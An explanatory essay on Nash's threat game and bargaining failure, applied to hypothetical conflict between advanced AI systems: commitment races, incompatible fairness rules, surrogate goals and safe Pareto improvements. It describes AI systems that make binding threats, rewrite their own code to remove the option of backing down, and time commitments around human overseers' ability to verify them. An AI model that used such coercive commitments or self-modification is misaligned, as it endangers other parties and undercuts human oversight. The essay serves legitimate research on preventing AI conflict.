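# Disagreement points, threats and bargaining failure in Nash-style models of AI conflict

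## Nash's threat game: how a worse breakdown can win a better deal

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies how two parties divide a gain they can get only by agreeing. Its modern form goes back to the mathematician John Nash, who showed in the early 1950s how the terms of a deal depend on what each party would have without one. A party can therefore improve its terms by making a breakdown of talks worse for the other side, even if it also hurts itself. Researchers on conflict between AI systems, many of them at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent large-scale suffering, have taken up the theory because advanced AI systems may be able to bind themselves to threats more firmly than people can. They ask what happens if both sides make breakdown terrible and then fail to agree.

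A game in table form lists what each player gets for every combination of choices. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, describe two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Each day, each vendor chooses between the airport, which has 80 customers, and the beach, which has 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally. The table gives their daily profits, with vendor 1's first.

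| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The entries are utilities, numbers that rank outcomes for one player and are scaled so that a gamble's utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. Using dollars as utilities means assuming that the vendors are risk-neutral. Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so the beach is a dominant strategy and the airport is a dominated one. Both vendors choosing the beach is also a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

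That equilibrium gives the vendors 300 and 100. It is not Pareto-efficient, because another arrangement would leave at least one vendor better off and neither worse off. If they tossed a coin each morning for the beach, and the loser went to the airport, they would average 420 and 140. No single cell of the table offers such an improvement.

### The bargaining problem

Many other arrangements would also give both vendors more than 300 and 100, respectively, and the two vendors would disagree about which to adopt. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) modeled this kind of dispute with two elements. The first is the set of utility pairs the parties can reach by agreement, including agreements to hold a lottery. The second is the pair (d1, d2) they receive if they don't agree, called the disagreement point or threat point.

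Nash did not try to follow the offers and counter-offers. He asked what any reasonable solution would have to satisfy, and ended up with four conditions, which Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, restate in modern terms:

- The solution does not depend on the units or the zero point of either party's utility, since those are arbitrary.
- It is Pareto-efficient.
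- If the parties would settle on a certain agreement when many are open to them, they settle on the same one when some of the others become unavailable.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same. Nash read this as equality of bargaining skill.

Only one rule, the Nash bargaining solution, meets all four. It selects the agreement that maximises (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2), the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

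The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that both are zero at the disagreement point and their product is largest at (1, 1). No reachable pair can then add up to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a pair would raise the product. The reachable set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side on the line u1 + u2 = 2. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the solution for the square. Cutting the square back to the reachable set removes only alternatives other than (1, 1), so (1, 1) remains the solution.

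The vendors' coin toss is the Nash solution when the disagreement point is (300, 100). The gains are 120 and 40, and no feasible pair of gains has a larger product. The Nash solution does not require equal gains. In Nash's barter example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, and their utility gains are 12 and 5. When the parties also have money that both value in proportion to its amount, each makes the same profit.

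Kalai and Smorodinsky objected in 1975 that Nash's rule can leave a party with less after its opportunities improve. Their own solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Kalai and Kalai point out that all the major solutions coincide when the parties can make side payments, which makes the choice of rule less important for the study of threats.

The 1950 paper rules out threats by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The disagreement point is therefore fixed by the situation.

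### Choosing the breakdown

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role. In the resulting variable-threat game the parties themselves create the disagreement point:

1. Each party chooses, independently of the other, what it will do if talks fail. This threat binds the party that makes it, and the two threats together determine (d1, d2).
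2. Knowing both threats, each party states a demand.
3. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for. If they are not, both parties carry out their threats and receive d1 and d2.

The demand stage alone can support almost any division. For example, a party that expects its opponent to insist on 7 out of 10 does best to ask for 3. Nash dealt with this by making it slightly uncertain which demands are compatible, so that asking for a little more slightly raises the risk of breakdown. As that uncertainty shrinks to zero, the only outcome left is the Nash bargaining solution, as Abreu and Pearce (2007) summarise in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*. The parties can thus choose their threats knowing what division each pair of threats will lead to.

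How much a threat is worth is easiest to see when payoffs transfer one for one, as money does between risk-neutral parties. Let S be the largest joint payoff available. Any division with u1 + u2 = S is then possible, and the two gains over the disagreement point always add up to S − d1 − d2. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so each party gains half of that amount:

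u1 = d1 + (S − d1 − d2)/2 = (S + d1 − d2)/2

u2 = d2 + (S − d1 − d2)/2 = (S − d1 + d2)/2

The threats affect the division only through the difference d1 − d2. They cannot change S, so whatever one party gains by threatening, the other loses. Party 1 wants the difference as large as possible and party 2 wants it as small as possible, which makes the choice of threats a zero-sum game even when the parties could gain a lot from cooperating. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit this observation to Lloyd Shapley and show how it can reveal an advantage that is otherwise hard to see. In their example, player 1 chooses between two rows and player 2 between two columns. The top row pays (2, 1) or (−1, −2), and the bottom row pays (−2, −1) or (1, 2). The game looks even because each player can guarantee itself 0. But player 1 gets 1 more than player 2 in the top row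 and 1 less in the bottom row, whichever column player 2 chooses. Player 1 therefore threatens to play the top row, and the best total of 3 is divided (2, 1) instead of (1.5, 1.5).

With side payments, the vendors can divide the full $680 they earn when vendor 1 has the beach and vendor 2 the airport. Each vendor's best threat is to go to the beach regardless, which leaves d1 − d2 at 200. The formula gives vendor 1 $440 and vendor 2 $240, so vendor 1 keeps the beach and pays vendor 2 $160 a day to stay away.

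Without transfers, the parties' payoffs no longer trade off one for one along the frontier of efficient agreements. The solution is then the point on the frontier where the line from the disagreement point rises as steeply as the frontier falls. Between the vendors' two best cells, the frontier falls by 1 for every 3 that vendor 1 gains, and the line from (300, 100) to (420, 140) rises at the same rate. Vendor 1 now wants to raise d1/3 − d2 and vendor 2 wants to lower it, so vendor 1 could gain by accepting a loss of almost 3 at breakdown to impose a loss of 1 on vendor 2. If the frontier curves, this exchange rate depends on where the agreement falls. Even then, the parties' interests in choosing threats remain strictly opposed, and Abreu and Pearce note that the game still has unique equilibrium payoffs.

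### An illustration: dividing 10

Suppose two agents can divide 10 between them if they agree and get nothing if they do not. Agent 1 can reduce agent 2's payoff by 5, but loses 1 itself by doing so. Agent 2 can reduce agent 1's payoff by 4, but loses 2. Before talks begin, each agent decides whether to commit to harming the other if the talks fail.

| | Agent 2 makes no threat | Agent 2 threatens |
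|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 makes no threat | disagreement (0, 0), split (5, 5) | disagreement (−4, −2), split (4, 6) |
| Agent 1 threatens | disagreement (−1, −5), split (7, 3) | disagreement (−5, −7), split (6, 4) |

In the bottom right cell, agent 1 would lose 4 from agent 2's threat and 1 from carrying out its own, while agent 2 would lose 5 from agent 1's threat and 2 from carrying out its own. The difference d1 − d2 is 2, so agent 1 gets (10 + 2)/2 = 6.

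Threatening is the dominant strategy for both agents. It raises agent 1's share by 2 whether or not agent 2 threatens, and agent 2's share by 1 whether or not agent 1 threatens. In general, a threat that would harm the other agent by h and the threatener by c shifts the split by (h − c)/2 in the threatener's favor. Agent 2 would do better if neither agent threatened, because it would get 5, but it would get only 3 if it alone held back.

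If the agents agree, neither carries out its threat, and their shares still add up to 10. But the threats make a breakdown worse. Without them, the pair would lose only the 10 they could have divided. With both threats in place, a breakdown would leave them with −12 between them, which is 22 less than if they had agreed.

The threatener's own losses somewhat limit the use of threats, since a threat with c above h would shift the split in the other side's favor. Kohlberg and Neyman extend the same logic to many players to study officials who can block other people's business. In one case, a large number of individuals need a regulator's approval to produce output, and the regulator's position is worth about 25% of that output in side payments. If a baseless refusal exposes the regulator to an expected punishment equal to a fraction c of the lost output, the value of the position is multiplied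 by (1 − c)². An expected punishment of half the lost output would reduce it to about 6%.

### Must a threat be credible?

The results so far depend on the threats being binding. If they aren't, and the talks in the illustration fail, agent 1 would do better to walk away, because hurting agent 2 would lower its own payoff by 1 and gain it nothing. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), which the nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg gave as a lecture in 1959, centres on this difficulty. Ellsberg observes that threats are inherently somewhat implausible because carrying them out is usually harmful to the threatener or irrational, and the threatener has to make the victim believe them anyway.

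Nash's model avoids the problem by definition. In the seminar recorded by Kuhn and colleagues, John Harsanyi describes cooperative games as those in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. In non-cooperative games they can do neither. Economists usually apply a stricter test to those games, Reinhard Selten's subgame perfection, which requires a strategy to be worth following at every point the game could reach, including after a breakdown. Neither threat in the illustration passes this test. If the players cannot bind themselves and the talks happen only once, the disagreement point returns to (0, 0) and the split to (5, 5).

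In Nash's model with transfers, a threat improves the threatener's deal only if carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener. A threat need not meet this condition to be believed, and Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, rejects the common argument that it must. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a man on a porch who threatens to stab himself unless the householder gives him $10. He would suffer far more than the householder, so in a Nash bargain the threat would count against him. He may still get the money if the householder believes him and has no chance to haggle.

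Economists have since rebuilt the threat game with an explicit bargaining process, partly to find out how much of Nash's result survives. In Houba and Bolt's *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game* (1997), the parties take turns making offers, and each refusal carries some risk that the talks end for good. Houba and Bolt analyse the subgame perfect equilibria of two versions, one in which the parties can commit to threats and one in which they cannot. Both versions give different results from the standard models. Houba and Bolt can recover the original results by adding further assumptions, which they conclude were implicit in the standard analysis. This is more awkward for Nash than the objection that threats may not be credible, since even binding threats do not produce his solution without the added assumptions.

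*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) finds that threats can work even when neither side can commit to anything. In its model, a potential aggressor demands concessions from a weaker party under threat of war. A lump-sum payment gives the weaker party little protection, presumably because the aggressor can take the money and threaten again. A continuous stream of transfers can sustain peace between risk-neutral parties, but it may fail when they are risk-averse.

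The strongest defence of Nash's solution comes from repeated games. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) first put the original two-stage game on a firmer footing by formalising a suggestion about equilibrium selection that Nash had made but not pursued. They then apply the same reasoning to indefinitely repeated games in which the players can sign binding contracts. They argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in these games than in Nash's one-shot setting. The reason is that a party can carry out a threat while talks continue, as a union does when it strikes during wage negotiations. The harm then serves a purpose because the other side can still give in.

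Their 2007 paper shows how this could work in detail. Two players bargain round after round, collecting payoffs as they go, and there is a small chance that either is a stubborn type who never lowers its demand. A rational player gains by imitating such a type, and the talks turn into a war of attrition. Each player's rate of giving in must be just high enough to keep the opponent willing to wait. With r as the rate of interest, player 1's rate is

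r × (what player 1 offers player 2 − d2) / (what player 2 demands − what player 1 offers player 2)

and player 2's rate has the same form. Oddly, the player with the higher rate is in the stronger position. If a player is likely to have given in by now and has not, the opponent grows more confident that it is facing a stubborn type.

Suppose the illustration's payoffs now accrue continuously, agent 1 demands 6, agent 2 holds out for 5, and both inflict their harms while they wait. Agent 1's rate is r × (4 + 7)/(5 − 4) = 11r and agent 2's is r × (5 + 5)/(6 − 5) = 10r. Agent 1's reputation for stubbornness therefore grows faster, and in equilibrium agent 2 has to make up the difference by giving in at the start with some probability. That probability approaches 1 as stubborn types become very rare. If agent 2 did no harm while waiting, the rates would be 9r and 6r and its position would be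 weaker still, so the harm is worth inflicting even though agent 2 also loses by it. Abreu and Pearce prove more generally that a player who demands its share under Nash's threat solution, and carries out Nash's threat in the meantime, can secure almost exactly that share.

This rescue requires an enforceable contract once the players settle. It also requires some chance, however small, that each player really is a stubborn type of exactly the Nash kind, and the model assumes that stubborn players truthfully announce their type. The argument therefore still depends on commitment, but only as the possibility that the other side cannot back down.

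### Agreement every time

In Nash's model, neither side suffers the loss of 22. Whatever disagreement point the threats create, the demand stage ends in an efficient agreement, so a worse breakdown changes the division but leaves the chance of breakdown at zero. This follows from the idealisations Nash listed in 1950, including that both parties are highly rational and fully know each other's preferences. Some later models with equally well-informed players allow for delay. Abreu and Pearce cite alternating-offer games with many equilibria, many of which involve substantial delay before the parties settle. Delay is only a partial loss, though, and those players do settle. For threats to end in breakdown, something else has to go wrong, such as one side misjudging what the other will accept, or two AI systems binding themselves to demands before either has seen the other's.

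## Commitment races and incompatible demands between AI systems

In the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Jesse Clifton (2020) treats commitment races and incompatible demands as risks of advanced AI. He asks how powerful AI systems could fail to reach agreements that would benefit all of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk posted the agenda in December 2019 but dated it January 2020.

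Clifton expects AI to change three abilities that matter in bargaining: making credible commitments, modifying oneself or creating successors, and modelling other agents. These could reinforce one another. If an agent can rewrite its own code, it can delete its option of backing down, and another agent that can inspect the code can confirm this. That would do much to solve Ellsberg's problem of making a threat believable when carrying it out would also hurt the threatener. Promises would become more believable too, and Clifton notes that enforceable contracts seem to have brought human societies large gains from trade. In some respects AI systems may find it harder to make themselves credible, since they lack signals that people evolved, such as visible anger.

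### Why rational parties fight

War destroys things the parties could have divided, so there should be some settlement that both prefer. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon defended three explanations of why rational parties might fight anyway:

- They cannot commit to keeping the terms of a settlement.
- They have private information about their chances of winning, and reasons to misrepresent it.
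- They cannot divide what they are fighting over or make up for it with side payments.

Clifton keeps the first two explanations and drops the third because of an example by Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth d to each. One wins a war with probability p, and fighting costs each of them c, so their expected payoffs from war are pd − c and (1 − p)d − c. If both trust a simulator that gives the same odds, they could run it once, give the whole territory to the simulated winner and avoid the cost of war. With a territory worth 100, a 60% chance of victory and a cost of 20, the expected payoffs are 40 and 20 from war, and 60 and 40 from the simulation. The scheme requires both countries to believe the simulator and honor the result, so any failure falls under one of the two explanations that Clifton keeps.

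Clifton cites a model by Fey and Ramsay in which each side knows its own strength but not the other's, and a costlier war makes agreement easier to reach. A peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough, because the settlement has to satisfy each side even when that side is as strong as it could be. If each side at its strongest expects to win 70 out of 100 by fighting, before costs, no division can satisfy both unless war costs each of them at least 20.

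Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's account to conflict between AI systems and people. Goldstein argues that information failures are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, and that commitment problems are likely because those capabilities may grow suddenly and upset any bargain. Goldstein adds that human armies limit wars by respecting obvious shared lines, such as borders or the sparing of cities, but AI systems may have neither cities nor territory. The overlap with Clifton is only weak evidence for these claims, since both start from Fearon.

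### Chicken

Fearon's commitment problem arises when parties have too little power to bind themselves. Clifton also worries about parties having too much of this power, and models the problem with the game of Chicken. In this model, standing firm means committing to carry out a threat unless the other side gives way.

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
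| Player 1 stands firm | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The game has two equilibria in which one player stands firm and the other yields, and each player prefers the one in which the other yields. In a third, mixed equilibrium, both choose at random. If the other player stands firm with probability q, the expected payoff is −q from yielding and (1 − q) − 10q from standing firm. These are equal when q is 0.1, so each player stands firm 10% of the time, both stand firm 1% of the time, and each expects −0.1. Both would be better off if neither could stand firm, since each would then get 0.

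The 1% risk of a crash depends on each player correctly estimating how likely the other is to stand firm. A player who puts that chance below 10% does best to stand firm, so if both put it at 5%, both stand firm and a crash is certain.

A player can escape this guesswork by moving first. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other with a choice between payoffs of −1 and −10. Both drivers have this incentive, so each has to act before the other.

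### The race to commit first

Clifton takes the idea of a commitment race from *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), a forum post that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2019. Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and do not care how the present situation came about. It runs as follows:

1. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate.
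2. It also gives in to credible threats, unless doing so would invite enough future threats to outweigh the loss.
3. An agent that commits first can therefore largely control what a later one does.
4. Each agent wants to commit as soon as possible. It also wants to learn and think more before doing anything drastic, but the pressure to be first makes it commit much sooner than would otherwise be best.
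5. Two agents may then commit in ignorance of each other and lock in an outcome that is disastrous for both.

An agent commits "first" in this sense if the other agent learns of its commitment before making its own. If one AI binds itself a year before another, but the second has not found out by the time it commits, the earlier date gives the first no advantage. An agent can learn of another's commitment by predicting or simulating it, without any message passing between them. Thinking about an opponent is therefore risky for these agents, because they may discover a commitment that they will then feel bound to accommodate.

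A commitment race removes the second stage of Nash's variable-threat game, because the agents lock in their demands as well as their threats.

People seldom make brutal threats or fight ruinous battles today, and Kokotajlo considers whether the same might hold for AI. Kokotajlo answers that people are bad at making binding commitments. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and she was lucky that she could not truly commit to it. An AI could make a binding commitment by altering its code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than people, and a reputation for giving in may matter less to them. Kokotajlo does not say that disaster is the default outcome, and describes the post's claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held".

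### Two ideas of a fair deal

Agents can end up in this position without wanting to exploit anyone. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and are locked into all-out war.

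An example shows how far the two rules can diverge. Suppose two agents can agree on any pair of payoffs in the area with corners at (0, 0), (0, 10), (6, 10) and (10, 0), and both get 0 if they do not agree. The efficient agreements lie on the line from (6, 10) to (10, 0), along which agent 2 loses 2.5 for every 1 that agent 1 gains.

The Nash solution is (6, 10), where the product of the gains is 60. The product falls along the rest of the line; at (7, 7.5), for example, it is 52.5. Each agent could gain at most 10, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them equal amounts, about (7.1, 7.1).

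If each agent insists on the rule that favors it, agent 1 demands 7.1 and agent 2 demands 10. An agreement that gives agent 1 7.1 leaves at most 7.1 for agent 2, so the demands are incompatible and both agents get 0. If they have also committed to punishing each other, they get less than 0.

Both rules are defensible, and *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution replaces only one of Nash's four conditions. Agents that follow different rules can also make compatible demands. If agent 1 had committed to Nash's rule and agent 2 to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, they would have demanded 6 and 7.1, with something left over. But agents that adopt a rule long before they know whom they will face cannot tell whether their demands will be compatible.

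*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of clash with small learning agents. In one game, two players repeatedly choose between B and S. They get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and nothing if they differ. Maximizing the total payoff favors B, while prioritizing the worse-off player favors S. Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately, as rival companies might, and then paired them. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the pairs usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did somewhat worse even when both agents had learned the same idea of fairness, and much worse when they had learned different ones.

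Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept several fairness rules and switch when they notice that the opponent is following a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of acceptable rules did not overlap. They were also easy to exploit, since an agent that accepts two rules ends up following whichever one a rigid opponent insists on. The experiments used toy games in which the players knew each other's rewards, so they show how the failure works but give little evidence of how often it would occur between advanced systems.

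### Careful and revocable commitments

Clifton sketches a remedy for two agents who want a prize worth 1 to each. An agent still threatens harm, but commits to carrying out the threat only if the other refuses a stated split, rather than whenever the other refuses to give up the whole prize. Both would prefer this to the original game if the split gives each more than it would expect from that game. Clifton suggests measuring that expectation by the mixed equilibrium of Chicken. With the payoffs above it is −0.1, so any division of the prize gives each agent more. The agents still have to choose a division, and Clifton proposes that they use a bargaining solution such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's. If both use the same solution, neither has to carry out its threat.

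As Clifton acknowledges, the remedy is brittle because it relies on a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Agents that use different solutions are in the same position as the two above, and agents that share a solution may still estimate the payoffs differently. In the earlier example of dividing 10, both agents threaten, the disagreement point is (−5, −7), and Nash's rule gives them 6 and 4. If agent 2 believes it would lose only 6.8 in a breakdown, it calculates its share as 4.1. The demands then add up to 10.1, and the excess of 0.1 causes a breakdown that leaves the pair 22 worse off in total than agreement would.

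Clifton suggests that the agents could instead commit to a more robust procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, which would leave room to correct small errors. But both agents would still have to commit to compatible procedures, and they might disagree about which to use.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in an April 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand during that delay.

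To avoid conflict, each system could demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment, but an opponent that sees this exception can exploit it by locking in a high demand and waiting for the system to back down. The center points out that each system may therefore conclude that it should keep its demand unconditional. Making a revocable demand amounts to yielding in Chicken, and it is attractive only to a system that thinks the other will probably stand firm.

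### Would capable agents avoid the trap?

The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to apparent commitments. Suppose someone demands $6 out of $10 and threatens to leave both sides with nothing if refused. Yudkowsky, who regards $5 as fair, would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other side would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so it would gain nothing from the demand, however early it committed.

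Kokotajlo agrees that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such cases well. But an agent that weighs only consequences would take the remaining $4 over nothing, so Yudkowsky's policy already departs from the reasoning Kokotajlo's argument addresses. Kokotajlo worries that developers may build that reasoning into AI, or that an AI may pick it up early and get caught in a race before it learns better. Standard decision theory and game theory recommend this reasoning, and it works well in many settings. Kokotajlo has since said that AI systems will probably cooperate better than people do, but still treats the problem as a priority.

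Yudkowsky's policy also works less well when the agents disagree about what is fair. In the example with the two bargaining solutions, agent 1 thinks agent 2 deserves 7.1, so it would accept agent 2's demand for 10 with a probability just under 71%. This is much better than certain conflict, but talks would still break down about 29% of the time even though agent 2 sincerely considers 10 fair.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, sees no strong reason to expect AI systems to converge on ways of bargaining similar enough to make their demands compatible. An agent that is unsure about its opponent may find it worth risking conflict, even though conflict is bad for everyone in hindsight. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and objects only to how confidently others dismiss the problem.

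Updateless decision-making is another proposed way out. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best before it received new information, even if another action looks better afterwards. It could learn that the other driver has removed their steering wheel and still drive straight, if a plan to do so would have deterred the other driver from removing it. Such an agent seems to have no need to rush into commitments or to avoid learning about its opponent. Yudkowsky makes this defence in a comment on Soto (2024), *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*.

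Soto replies that an updateless agent can learn anything, but must still decide in advance which information may change its actions. In Chicken, letting its actions depend on the opponent's commitment can prevent a crash but makes the agent exploitable, while ignoring that commitment preserves its bargaining power but may lead to a crash. The right choice depends on the agent's initial beliefs about other agents, and agents with different initial beliefs may choose plans that clash. Two updateless agents that each initially think the other has a 5% chance of standing firm will drive into each other. DiGiovanni likewise concludes that updatelessness helps with commitments that overlook basic contingencies, but leaves agents with an incentive to limit how much their choices depend on each other's.

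Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. As an AI gets better at Go, beating a human becomes easier, but beating a copy of itself doesn't, because the copy improves at the same rate. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing against the copy, since smarter agents get better both at coordinating and at getting a little more for themselves.

### Transparency

If each AI system in the 60% example could see the other's commitment at once, they could not both lock in the demand by accident. Clifton makes a similar point about countries, which can detect a rival's attempt to build a doomsday device if they monitor the rival closely. But a commitment is useful only if others can see it, and a driver has little reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody is watching. Instant visibility would therefore also reward whichever system commits first.

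Clifton leaves open which effect is stronger, but suggests that if AI systems are becoming harder for people to interpret, they may have a reason to make commitments early, while overseers can still verify them.

### A proposed solution and its flaw

The April 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it simulates the other side. Neither agent would then see the other's threats until it had committed, so neither would gain by making extreme ones.

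The post also describes how to limit the losses from small errors. Two agents commit to shares of a pie without looking at each other's choice. If both ask for 49%, both get it. If both ask for 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each round of punishment shrinks both shares and triggers a smaller round, until both agents have 47% and 6% of the pie is lost.

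Four days after publication, the post's author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could generally refuse to back down but make an exception for any opponent that locked in an ultimatum before learning of the exception. This would spare the agent some fights without encouraging ultimatums, because opponents that knew of the exception would not qualify for it. But if agents reason this way, an opponent that blindly locks in an ultimatum wins after all, and the race may return.

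The author still thinks the penalty rule might stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster, but this depends on how severe the penalties are. If each agent destroyed a full 1% for every 1% it fell short, both would lose another 2% each round until nothing was left.

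## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements: making breakdown less costly

The remedies in the previous section try to make the agents' demands compatible. Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements instead reduce the damage when demands clash. But in Nash's theory this damage is also a source of bargaining power. If a party made itself harder to hurt, it would get a better deal, and the other side would look for a way around the change. The proposals therefore leave each side's bargaining position unchanged and alter only what actually happens if talks fail.

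### Surrogate goals

Suppose an AI negotiator wants to prevent the burning of banknotes as much as it wants to prevent an attack on its owner's factory. An extortionist can then threaten to burn some of its own banknotes, and the negotiator will take this as seriously as a threat to the factory. If the talks fail, the extortionist burns the banknotes and leaves the factory intact.

The Center on Long-Term Risk traces the idea to unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did there in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) and compared such a goal to a honeypot, a decoy that draws attacks away from the real target.

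Clifton puts numbers on the idea. In the table, the target's real payoff comes first and the threatener's second.

| | Threat to the true goal | Threat to the surrogate goal | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

Without the middle column, the game has two pure-strategy equilibria. In one, the threatener makes a threat and the target gives in, and in the other, the threatener makes no threat because the target would refuse. If each side expects the equilibrium it prefers, the threatener makes a threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out, so the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2.

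Now suppose the target hands the decision to a representative that treats an attack on the surrogate goal as a loss of 10. The threatener does equally well with either threat if the representative gives in, and 0.1 better with the surrogate threat if the representative refuses, so the threatener switches to the surrogate goal. The representative still chooses between −5 and −10, so it should give in as often as the target would have, but the target loses nothing when the representative refuses.

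The surrogate goal does not help the target resist threats, and it makes threats slightly more attractive. A threat to the true goal is worth making if the target's chance of giving in is above 2/7, or 28.6%, while for the surrogate goal the threshold is about 27.5%.

The threatener also has to believe that the target has the surrogate goal, or it will go back to threatening the target's true goal. Clifton expects this to be hard because advanced AI systems are unlikely to have goals that others can easily identify. They would have to demonstrate the surrogate goal through their actions, which could interfere with their real goals. The target might be able to prove that it has the surrogate goal with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. It would then not have to reveal how it will respond to a threat.

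Another problem is that an agent that adopts one surrogate goal may, by the same reasoning, adopt another to protect the first, and so on. Each new goal has to cost the threatener slightly less to threaten than the last. If the cost fell by 0.1 each time, ten surrogate goals would halve it to 1, and a threat would be worthwhile whenever its chance of success was above 1/6. The target could end up giving away much more than with a single surrogate goal.

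The threatener may also know more than the target about the downsides of carrying out each threat, such as how third parties would react. Baumann (2019) models this uncertainty in *Surrogate goals and private information*. The uncertainty makes it hard to redirect threats without changing the threatener's incentives. If threatening the surrogate goal has only slightly smaller downsides for a typical threatener, some threateners will still prefer to target the true goal. Making the downsides small enough to attract them all would encourage threats from others who would not otherwise have made any.

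In the earlier example of dividing 10, both agents threaten, the disagreement point is (−5, −7) and the split is (6, 4). Suppose both agents adopt surrogate goals and each still loses as much from its own threat as before. Their representatives still bargain as if a breakdown meant (−5, −7), so the split stays at (6, 4). But in a real breakdown each agent now loses only that amount, so the payoffs are (−1, −2). Breakdown leaves the pair 13 worse off in total than agreement, instead of 22.

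The split stays the same only if the representatives treat the surrogate threats as serious. Suppose agent 2 alone adopts a surrogate goal, and its representative bargains from the real payoffs of (−5, −2). Agent 2 would then get 6.5 instead of 4 under Nash's rule, and agent 1 would do better to threaten agent 2's true goal again.

### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later developed a more general version of the idea. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), they imagine that two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. Aliceland's payoff comes first.

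| | Bobbesia: army, demands | Bobbesia: army, refrains | Bobbesia: no army, demands | Bobbesia: no army, refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland: army, demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland: army, refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland: no army, demands | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland: no army, refrains | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Going without an army is a dominated choice, since an armed neighbour would invade. That leaves the four cells at the top left, where each country wants to be the only one to demand the desert, and if both demand it, they go to war.

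The two parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions, whose judgment they trust but cannot predict. By default, each parliament tells its commission to do the best it can for its country. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose a different pair of instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and both must treat a clash of demands as if it were war, for instance because their pay would fall as much as it would in a war. The commissions then face the same four pairs of payoffs: (−3, −3), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). They should therefore demand or refrain exactly as they would have with armies. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3.

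Each country gains 4 whenever the commissions would have gone to war, and otherwise gets the same payoff as before. For example, in the mixed equilibrium each commission demands the desert 25% of the time, and war breaks out 1 time in 16, so the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

Each instruction must apply only if the other country issues the matching one, because an unarmed country facing an armed one would get −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that such conditional instructions can form an equilibrium of a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's.

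### What makes an improvement safe

A changed game is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on the original if every player is certain to get at least as much as the original game would have given them. The players judge this by their own utilities, whatever utilities they give their representatives. The improvement is strict if at least one player has some chance of getting more.

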